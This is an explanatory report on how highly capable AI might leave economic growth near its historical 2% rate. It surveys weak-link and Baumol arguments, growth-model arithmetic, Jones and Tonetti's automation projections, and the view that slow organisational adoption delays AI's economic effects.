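# Untransformative AI: how advanced AI could be built and still leave the economy largely unchanged

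## What it would mean for advanced AI to leave the economy unchanged

Untransformative AI is a scenario in which people build highly capable AI and the economy changes little. Any company can rent a system that drafts contracts, writes software, reads medical scans and plans experiments about as well as professionals do. Output per person in the richest countries still grows by about 2% a year. Most adults have jobs, hospitals and building sites rely on human labour, and wages make up most of national income. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises the growth literature as contrasting "explosive" futures with "bottleneck-limited" ones, and untransformative AI is one of the latter.

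This scenario has some historical precedent. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, the car, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. Growth might well have slowed without these inventions, so a technology can matter enormously just by keeping the rate at 2%. "Unchanged" therefore refers to the economy's growth rate and broad shape, and AI could still be useful, profitable and widespread.

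In this report, advanced AI means AI that can do most of the thinking work people are paid to do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Untransformative AI is advanced AI that does not have that effect.

### Tasks, productivity and growth

Economists who study automation usually divide the economy into tasks, such as writing an invoice, laying a pipe or setting a broken wrist. A job consists of many tasks, and machines take over single tasks far more often than whole jobs. The automated share is the fraction of all tasks that machines do. It is hard to measure because the list of tasks keeps changing. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, estimate that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800.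 People moved on to other tasks, and the resulting economy grows at 2% a year.

Productivity is output per unit of input. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025) explains that the usual measure is labour productivity, or gross domestic product (GDP) per hour worked. Total factor productivity measures output relative to both capital and labour, so it rises when the same people produce more with the same equipment. The research organisation RAND splits growth in labour productivity into better-qualified workers, more capital per worker, and growth in total factor productivity. The split matters for AI because a boom in data centres can raise output per hour just by adding capital.

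A gain in productivity can change the level of income or its growth rate, and people often confuse the two. Suppose AI makes every office 10% more efficient over five years and then brings no further gains. Growth rises for five years and falls back, and the country stays about 10% richer than it would have been. The claim that AI will permanently raise the growth rate is much stronger, because income would then move further above its previous path every year. Even so, a small rise in the growth rate takes time to show. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, considers an increase in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. After ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise, which is a substantial gain but has happened before.

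If income grows by a factor of F over T years, the annual growth rate is F^(1/T) − 1. A prediction that incomes will double in 15 years therefore implies growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year. A tenfold increase over the same period requires 16.6% a year.

| Annual growth | Time to double | Income after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times today's |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
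| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 51 times |

An economy that doubled in 15 years would be growing more than twice as fast as the richest countries have over the long run, though more slowly than many predictions for AI. The range from 2% to 30% annual growth is wide, so two people who both expect AI to be "big" may expect growth rates that differ by a factor of ten.

### Why the definition goes by effect

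The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky applied the term to AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He defined it by impact rather than resemblance to a human mind because he wanted to know how much was at stake. For example, a system that reads the scientific literature and designs experiments might bring about such a transition while lacking many ordinary human abilities.

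Because "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in several ways. AI meets it, for example, if it can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the broad one too.

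Untransformative AI is AI that passes the ability test without a great transition following, so AI can be "advanced but untransformative" without contradiction. Whether that situation could last depends on economics and politics, not on definitions. Davidson, who takes very fast growth seriously, also separated AI's abilities from its economic effects. In a summary for Coefficient Giving, he put the chance of explosive growth, given human-level AI, at more than one in three, which leaves a chance of up to two-thirds that explosive growth would not follow.

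Some writers define transformative AI by its abilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as a set of algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people and so, "if implemented", automate human labour entirely. Under this definition, AI could count as transformative even if nobody used it. Most of the dispute about untransformative AI is about whether AI this capable would be implemented.

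Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce the confusion by distinguishing three levels of transformative change. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A broad rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human progress, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the necessary knowledge and resources.

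Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative". AI as important as electricity would therefore be transformative in their terms but untransformative in the sense used here. They also base their levels on the potential for change, since nobody can be sure of the effect in advance. That is reasonable for forecasting, but it makes the levels poorly suited to this report's question, because unused AI also has potential.

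In everyday use, "transformative" has an even looser meaning. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that AI may be "transformative" in the way the internet was, raising productivity and changing habits, but that growth rates probably won't accelerate. In the terms used here, that is a forecast of untransformative AI. Open Philanthropy published a separate note to explain that it had in mind a much larger change than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

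Growth thresholds give a firmer line, though researchers set them at different levels. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative" for AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Davidson calls growth above 30% explosive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses nearly the same threshold but measures growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so a rapid recovery from a disaster does not count. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a far lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires total factor productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average. If that average is around 1% a year, as is typical of rich countries, 3–5% would be enough.

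The lower bar fits the comparison to the industrial revolution better. Anton Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since then. Over two centuries, that is only 1.5% a year. The revolution moved economies from near-stagnation to steady growth, but growth never approached 30%. So a lasting jump from 2% to 6% might deserve the comparison even though it would be far from explosive. Growth that stays around 2% is clearly untransformative and growth of 30% is clearly transformative, but people will disagree about a lasting 4% or 5%.

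### From ability to output

Four things have to happen before a capable system makes a country much richer. The system must be able to do the work at an acceptable cost and with few enough mistakes. People must permit its use and adopt it. It must take over whole processes, because a process that needs a person at one step can go no faster than that person. And the automated processes must add up to a large rise in total output.

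Whether AI is allowed to act autonomously can by itself make a large difference to economic growth. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a simulated economy that limits AI to the role of a tool with one that lets it act as an autonomous agent. GDP grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the agent economy. The median difference is 2.6 points, which suggests that a minority of very fast simulated runs pulls the average up. The agent simulation also assumes that researchers have solved AI safety, so these figures are closer to an estimate of the growth that might be lost by restricting AI than to a forecast.

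Driverless taxis show why automating most of a process may not be enough to save labour. *When Will AI Transform the Economy*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes how Waymo's cars long drove themselves with a human safety monitor on board. Such a car may handle nearly every mile and still save no wages. About fifteen years after the first demonstration drives, errors became rare enough for Waymo to remove the monitor, which made it possible to run a fleet around the clock with very little labour. Driverless fleets still needed some staff. At Cruise, a rival firm, remote workers each watched over 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

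Anthropic, the AI developer, has built a model that quantifies much the same chain. Its inputs are mainly the fraction of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, the productivity gain per task, and how far AI replaces workers rather than helping them. A crude version multiplies just the first three. Suppose AI can help with half of all tasks, people use it for 40% of those, and it saves 30% of the cost each time. The gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6% of output. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, after which the boost ends. All three values are invented, but multiplying them shows how AI with impressive abilities can produce only a modest total gain.

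The chain can break at different links, and each break produces a different future.

| Scenario | Where the chain breaks | What people would see |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | Ability | Systems stop improving, or cost too much to run, before they can do most thinking work |
| Key work stays with people | Use, or the automation of whole processes | Capable systems on sale, with people still doing work that total output depends on |
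| AI spreads slowly | The same links, but only for a time | Ordinary growth for years or decades, then faster growth |
| AI does nearly everything and growth stays ordinary | Total output | Few people in production, and growth near its old rate |

Untransformative AI in the strict sense means that key work stays with people. AI may be unable to do that work, since a system can be capable of most thinking work and still be unable to nurse a patient or rewire a house. Or laws, professional rules or customers may require a person. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a discussion of an essay by Dourado, an economist, emphasizes the second reason. On this view, the main obstacles to productivity in some of the largest sectors are regulatory, legal and social, and better technology does not remove them. In either case, the economy stays largely unchanged only if the remaining work is a weak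 link, a task whose low output limits total output however productive everything else becomes.

In any single year, slow spread looks the same as untransformative AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe one mechanism for slow spread from a model of AI as "genius on demand". At first the new supply of intelligence is largely wasted, because managers have designed their workflows for routine problems, and they redesign them only later. If this is the only obstacle, the diffusion gap, meaning the delay between what AI could do and what it does, eventually closes, whereas untransformative AI requires it to stay open.

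Most growth models rule out ordinary growth after near-total automation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review those models and find that full automation of production would dramatically raise the growth rate and lower labour's share of income. Anyone who expects otherwise has to show which assumption fails. "Untransformative" is also probably the wrong word for such a world, because Trammell and Korinek count AI as transformative if it breaks either the stable growth of output per person or the stable share of income that goes to workers. AI that left growth at 2% but reduced workers' share of income to almost nothing would meet the second condition.

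### AI-Fizzle

The closest thing to an established name for these futures is "AI-Fizzle", which has had two meanings. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak coined it in *Five Worlds of AI* for a world in which AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. They compared this to nuclear power, whose promise remains mostly unrealised decades after the first excitement. They observed that many people would blame politics more than engineering for that, and asked whether AI could also fizzle "by political fiat", but did not pursue the question. They suggested instead that people may remain the cheaper and more dependable choice for most jobs if the data and computation that AI needs rise steeply with performance and reliability.

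In AI-Fizzle, AI's abilities stall. In "Futurama", another of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, AI does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost and brings about a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. None of the five combines the abilities of Futurama with the economy of AI-Fizzle. Aaronson and Barak said they were sketching extremes and might leave things out, but this omission matters because it treats economic effects as following automatically from ability.

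A later definition on LessWrong credits their post but uses a different test. It applies the term AI-Fizzle to every future in which transformative AI never arrives and AI's overall effect stays below that of the industrial revolution or the computer revolution. Because "transformative" describes AI's effect, the definition includes AI that could do most jobs but does few of them.

The broader meaning is more useful here, but it covers both failed research and people's successful refusal to let AI do key work, which call for different responses. Aaronson and Barak thought regulation would hardly matter in a fizzle. That is right if AI stalls, but if laws reserve key work for people, regulation causes the outcome. The comparison with computers also sets a low bar, since AI that merely equalled the computer revolution would not count as a fizzle, although growth might stay at 2%.

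### What AI can do in late 2026

By October 2026 the leading systems write and test software, prove new mathematical results and do computer work that would take a skilled person many hours. Agrawal and colleagues describe AI agents that can assist or replace people in many professional fields. People still set the direction of longer work and step in during much of it, and machines are further behind people at physical tasks than at mental ones.

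Whether this already amounts to advanced AI is disputed. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that some researchers say artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is already here, and adds that the transformative economic effects have yet to come. Progress could still stall, but it would have to do so soon to be the reason the economy stays as it is. The better the systems get, the more the scenario depends on the work that people keep.

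## The view that work left to people limits the whole economy

The main economic argument for untransformative AI is that even if machines become almost unlimited at most tasks, total output would still depend on the tasks people do, because no amount of software makes up for a shortage of nurses. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) set out a widely used version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, concluding that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

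### The Baumol effect

The argument starts from a pattern that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Suppose a factory worker's output doubles, while a barber still needs half an hour for each haircut. The factory can pay higher wages, and barbers will leave for the factory unless their pay rises too. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people want roughly as many haircuts as before, they spend a larger share of their income on them. The Baumol effect is this rise in the relative cost and spending share of activities whose productivity lags behind the rest. As those activities take up more of the economy, average productivity growth falls towards theirs.

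Farming became much more productive, but this did not make the rest of the economy grow at the same pace. A single combine harvester does the work of dozens of people who once threshed grain by hand. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and agriculture's share of output and employment fell towards zero. Manufacturing's share has also fallen in many countries.

Ramani and Wang write in their essay for The Gradient that technology made televisions and food much cheaper and raised wages generally. But health care and education still need many hours of human work, so their relative prices rose and people now spend more of their income on them. They also cite Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in US data that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed overall productivity growth.

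Charles Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2019 model, uses computing as his example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), he says today's desktop computers have roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. US income per person still kept growing at about 2% a year.

The Baumol effect limits how far progress in one part of the economy can raise the growth rate of the whole. It does not make anyone poorer. People can afford expensive health care because so many other things became cheap.

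### From two tasks to many

Ramani and Wang illustrate the limit with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. They say that if AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. Suppose 100 workers start out evenly divided, each produces one essay or one building, and people want equal numbers of both. The economy produces 50 of each. After the speed-up, one worker can write about 100 essays and the other 99 can build, so the economy produces about 99 of each. Making writing a million times faster would add only about one more of each, because 99 of the 100 workers are already building.

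The doubling depends on writers becoming builders. If they cannot, there are still only 50 buildings, and output does not rise, because the extra essays are worth nothing to people who want essays and buildings in fixed proportion.

In practice people accept some substitution. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. When σ is zero, people need tasks in fixed proportions. When it is below 1, scarce tasks are weak links that hold back total output. When it is 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. Jones traces the idea of weak links to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

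Aghion and colleagues built a model with very many equally important tasks. If X is the output of a single task, total output Y is:

Y = (average of X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

For example, when σ = 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/X. A task with a huge output adds almost nothing to that average, so the average depends mostly on the tasks with small outputs. As σ approaches zero, total output approaches the output of the scarcest task.

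Now suppose machines make a share β of all tasks free and unlimited. The calculation has four steps.

1. At the start, L workers spread evenly over all tasks. Each task has an output of L, and so does the economy.
2. The output of the freed tasks becomes infinite. Because the exponent is negative, those tasks drop out of the average, and only the remaining share, 1−β, still counts.
3. The workers move to the remaining tasks, so each of these now has L/(1−β) workers.
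4. Total output becomes (1−β)^(σ/(σ−1)) × L/(1−β), which simplifies to L × (1−β)^(1/(σ−1)).

Output therefore rises by a factor of (1−β)^(1/(σ−1)). If the workers cannot move, step 3 does not happen and the factor is only (1−β)^(σ/(σ−1)). The figures below are calculated from these two expressions and are not estimates from any of the papers.

| σ | Half of tasks free, workers move | Nine-tenths free, workers move | Half free, workers cannot move | Nine-tenths free, workers cannot move |
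|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 times | 10 times | No gain | No gain |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 10 times | About 2,150 times | 5 times | About 215 times |

An unlimited supply of half of everything the economy does can thus leave it only two or three times as rich. But weak links by themselves do not guarantee a small effect. Even with a σ of 0.3, which is fairly pessimistic, the economy can become 27 times as rich as today's, which would not be "largely unchanged". For AI to change little, it must also automate only a modest share of tasks, or automate them slowly, or displace people who cannot do the remaining work. The formula excludes this last possibility because it assumes that a redundant accountant can immediately work as a nurse as well as anyone else.

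### A one-off rise and what follows it

Once a task is free and unlimited, improving it further adds nothing. After the rise shown in the table, output per person grows only as fast as people improve at the work they still do. The gain is a one-time increase in the level of output, though it may be very large.

How transformative the change feels depends on how long it takes. At σ = 0.3, freeing half of all tasks multiplies output by 2.7. That adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth if spread over fifty years, or about 3.4 points if spread over thirty. Growth would at least double for a generation or two before falling back, so people living through it might not consider the change untransformative.

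Firms can also keep automating more tasks. If they automate a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and machines are plentiful, the same formula implies annual growth of roughly x/(1−σ). At σ = 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year yields 2% growth. Growth of 10% would require automating 7% a year, which halves the share of tasks left to people about every ten years. Growth of 30% would require automating 21% a year, which halves that share about every three years.

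Aghion and colleagues simulated gradual automation. People do every task at the start, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, at a pace that produces long-run growth of 2%. Eventually machines do nearly everything, yet growth stays at 2% and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are scarce and essential, and therefore very expensive. This is probably the most useful result for anyone defending the untransformative scenario, because it shows that even near-complete automation is compatible with ordinary growth. To raise growth above 2%, AI would have to take over the remaining human work faster than earlier machines did, since steady automation may be what has produced 2% growth all along.

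### How low is σ?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, sets out the two kinds of evidence behind the case for σ below 1. The paper uses a value of 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti first point to a large literature on how easily firms substitute machines for workers overall. Gechert and colleagues review that literature and find an average elasticity of 0.3, while Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms changing which tasks they automate. Substitution between fixed tasks should be harder, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

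Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment. If cheap computing easily replaced other inputs, firms would buy so much of it that its share would rise as its price fell. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. A σ below 1 predicts this kind of decline as computing gets cheaper.

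The evidence makes a σ below 1 plausible but does not settle its exact value, and the table shows how much that value matters. The evidence also comes entirely from machines that could do only some tasks. A system that can do most thinking work might let firms reorganise production to need less of the scarce work, which would have an effect like that of a higher σ.

Jones and Tonetti use σ to estimate how much unlimited AI would add to today's economy. Software makes up about 2% of US output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%, and with σ at 0.3 by less than 1%. They then suppose that AI can do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, and that such work earns a third of national income. With σ at 0.3, the economy becomes about 18% larger.

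The 18% gain depends heavily on the assumptions that displaced office workers produce nothing elsewhere and that firms build no additional machines. If the displaced workers instead join the other half of the workforce and are just as good at that work, the gain rises to about 48% with the same σ. If firms then add machines and buildings until these are back at their old ratio to output, the economy ends up 2.7 times its original size, the same as in the table for half of all tasks. These last two figures are again simple arithmetic on Jones and Tonetti's assumptions. The low estimate fits the first years after a sudden change, before people have retrained and firms have added machines and buildings, but it is a poor guide to the long run unless most people can never retrain.

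### Research has weak links too

AI might avoid these limits by speeding up research, since new ideas could improve or automate the remaining work. But research has weak links too. Ramani and Wang imagine a laboratory where the work is summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI summarises papers instantly, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. Jones gives an example from mathematics, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

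Aghion and colleagues model the production of ideas the same way as the production of goods, with many tasks and a σ below 1. A one-off increase in the automated share of research makes each researcher more productive, because researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks. The effect on long-run growth depends on whether ideas get harder to find as people discover more of them. If they do, growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, but the stock of ideas stays permanently larger than it would have been.

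That permanent gain may be modest, because ideas get harder to find as more are discovered. Jones and Tonetti's projections use a value from earlier research for how quickly this happens. Under that value, a permanent tenfold increase in effective research effort would eventually raise the stock of ideas only about 2.2 times.

Continuing automation has a larger effect. Aghion and colleagues find that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, effective research effort grows exponentially even with a fixed number of researchers. This raises growth permanently but does not make it explode. If machines take over every research task, income in the model becomes infinite in finite time. So when σ is below 1, going from 99% to 100% automation of research has a far larger effect than going from 98% to 99%.

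More recent models differ on how tight this limit is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances quickly enough. The paper's own model gives a different reason to doubt explosive growth. AI makes it easier for a firm to combine distant fields of knowledge, but it also helps rivals replace the firm's product sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore choose safer, more incremental projects. Knowledge may still grow faster because discoveries come more often, so the effect weakens the case for an explosion without ruling one out.

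### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Jones and Tonetti do the most to quantify the argument. In their model, a machine or a person can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at that point, so the firm gains nothing from the switch at first. It gains later because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

To measure this, they estimated what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, the automated share in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculated that machines' productivity at a typical task had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The rest of productivity growth, including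 people's improvement at their tasks, came to about zero.

They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. Improving machines on a fixed list of tasks soon stops helping, as the weak-link argument predicts. But the result also counts against the case for untransformative AI, because it makes the spread of automation to new tasks the main source of past growth.

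Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. If the true rate of automation was half what the AI tool reported, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. They mark the paper as preliminary, and the estimates have changed as the work has progressed. An earlier abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different measure, compared with 3 in the March 2026 version. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

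To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In one, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole. In the other, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where machines' annual improvement exceeded people's by 9.5 percentage points. For each rate, they consider one case in which machines eventually do every task and another in which people always keep about 3% of tasks. They also consider a middle case, in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

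| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people always keep about 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually slows to people's own rate of improvement |

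Under the private-business setting, income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. The three assumptions about the last few tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom, make no visible difference for 75 years.

The projection supports nearly ordinary growth for several decades, but not permanently. In the middle case under the same setting, growth eventually climbs towards 19% a year. The climb is so slow because the feedback between output and ideas is slightly too weak to sustain an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's measure of its strength must exceed 1 for growth to explode when the human share only shrinks towards zero. It is 0.95 for private business and about 2 for the computer industry. Growth stays low permanently only if people always keep some essential tasks, and this is an unexplained assumption of the model. Jones and Tonetti give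 examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building, but this is a much weaker claim than that people will always do such work.

A bigger question is whether either setting describes AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes weak links. The speed of automation also matters. Machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in the slow setting and about 4% in the fast one. If AI became able to do most thinking work and firms adopted it within ten years, the rate would be well above both. The historical data cannot show whether that will happen, so the slow setting is a forecast of what follows if AI spreads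 through the economy at about the speed of earlier machines.

### What double-digit growth would require

Weak links also give sceptics less to prove. Ramani and Wang argue that AI must transform every essential sector and every step of innovation to produce explosive growth, so a sceptic needs to identify only one that it won't transform. In 2023 they proposed several possible obstacles, including physical dexterity, know-how that experts have never written down, and political resistance to new technology. Their technical doubts have held up least well, because they thought that shortages of data and money might soon stop AI models from improving. But their argument still holds if even one of these obstacles lasts and affects essential work. The economist Pascual Restrepo argues that much of the work left to people need not be essential.

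Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make a similar case about the next 10 to 15 years. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI's abilities, and they agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. In a textbook model, each additional machine adds less output because there are too few workers to use the machines. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears, and growth can reach double digits with unremarkable-looking parameter values. Moll and Imas argue that such models make five assumptions, all of which must hold for this result to follow.

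1. **Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** Large gains in software or finance would not be enough.
2. **People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** This is the weak-link argument from the buyer's side. Spending may shift instead to messy jobs that resist automation, to relational goods, which people value partly because a person provides them, or to things that depend on scarce physical inputs.
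3. **Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.**
4. **AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** Jones explains why weak links raise this risk: when every link is essential, an attacker who damages one of them can do very costly harm.
5. **AI automates research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.**

A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. But they are not independent, because AI good enough to automate the whole economy would very likely be good enough to automate much of research. The fifth condition may not be strictly necessary. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, growth accelerates without limit once machines do all ordinary production, even if technology keeps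 improving at its usual pace. The second condition matters more, since consumers who turn to human services would slow growth however good AI became at everything else.

Moll and Imas consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the period they consider, and have bet money against even faster growth. They add that Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast.

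That baseline only partly supports the scenario. After 15 years of such growth, people would be between a third and a half richer than with 2% growth, a much larger effect than the 13% by 2060 in Jones and Tonetti's slow projection. Economists can therefore agree that weak links will prevent an explosion and still expect very different economies in the 2030s. Moll and Imas also decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so their case is equally consistent with AI transforming the economy late.

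## The view that transformation is slow, not absent

Unlike Moll and Imas, some writers who expect little change in the next 10 to 15 years also predict what comes later. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change much more slowly than software. The best-known version is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. The title misleads many readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. But he and Kapoor deny that better models quickly lead to a different economy.

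### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. First, researchers invent methods and train models. Companies then build products, since few people use a language model on its own. People and firms adopt the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organisations, professions and governments reorganise around the technology.

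In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. The language model comes first, then the AI code editor, then individuals who make simple apps with it, and finally "extreme personalization". He explains this last stage in his keynote. If AI could write huge programs without bugs or security holes, it would make little sense for billions of people to share one program. Each firm might write its own, and the software industry might shrink or disappear. Narayanan says this is speculation, but it would be a much larger change than giving programmers a better tool.

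In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, the original essay says that "the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" sets the limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that individuals learn new tools slowly but fairly predictably, while changes to laws and institutions are much harder to predict. Those changes require many parties to act together and may not happen for a very long time. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

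Slow adoption can also hold back invention. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each version had to gather experience on real roads before engineers could build a better one. Medicine has a similar problem. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If AI can learn a job only by doing it, developers have to wait until people have used one model before they can build the next.

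Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating access to AI as use of it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Usage has since grown, but the distinction still matters because a company can buy AI for every employee without changing how the company operates.

Narayanan's 2026 keynote applies the same argument to much more capable systems. He says the last stage takes decades and "has not really started yet", even in software, where adoption has been fastest. He divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. AI speeds up the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. If that third took no time and nothing else changed, an engineer would produce at most 1.5 times as much. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing, which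 would make the gain smaller.

He also goes further than the original essay, saying that the economic potential is "already there". Even if models stopped improving, he expects people to remove the remaining barriers over a couple of decades by making AI reliable, connecting it to existing systems, supplying it with professional know-how that nobody has written down, and changing regulations that forbid productive uses. No laboratory can do all this with its next model, so he thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

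Reliability doesn't fit this argument well, because unreliability is a fault in the model that a laboratory could conceivably fix. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Two agents can both score 70% on a benchmark and differ greatly in usefulness. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it just those tasks, but one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task is nearly useless without supervision. Some of the delay that Narayanan attributes to organisations may therefore be due to abilities the models lack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers slow diffusion an excuse for that lack of ability.

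Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without human help. Still, they think many limits on the speed of change lie outside the computer. For example, even with a cleverer model, new medical treatments would need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

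The usual precedent is the electrification of factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly just as major innovations were arriving in microelectronics and communications. Electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. According to History News Network's retelling of David's argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

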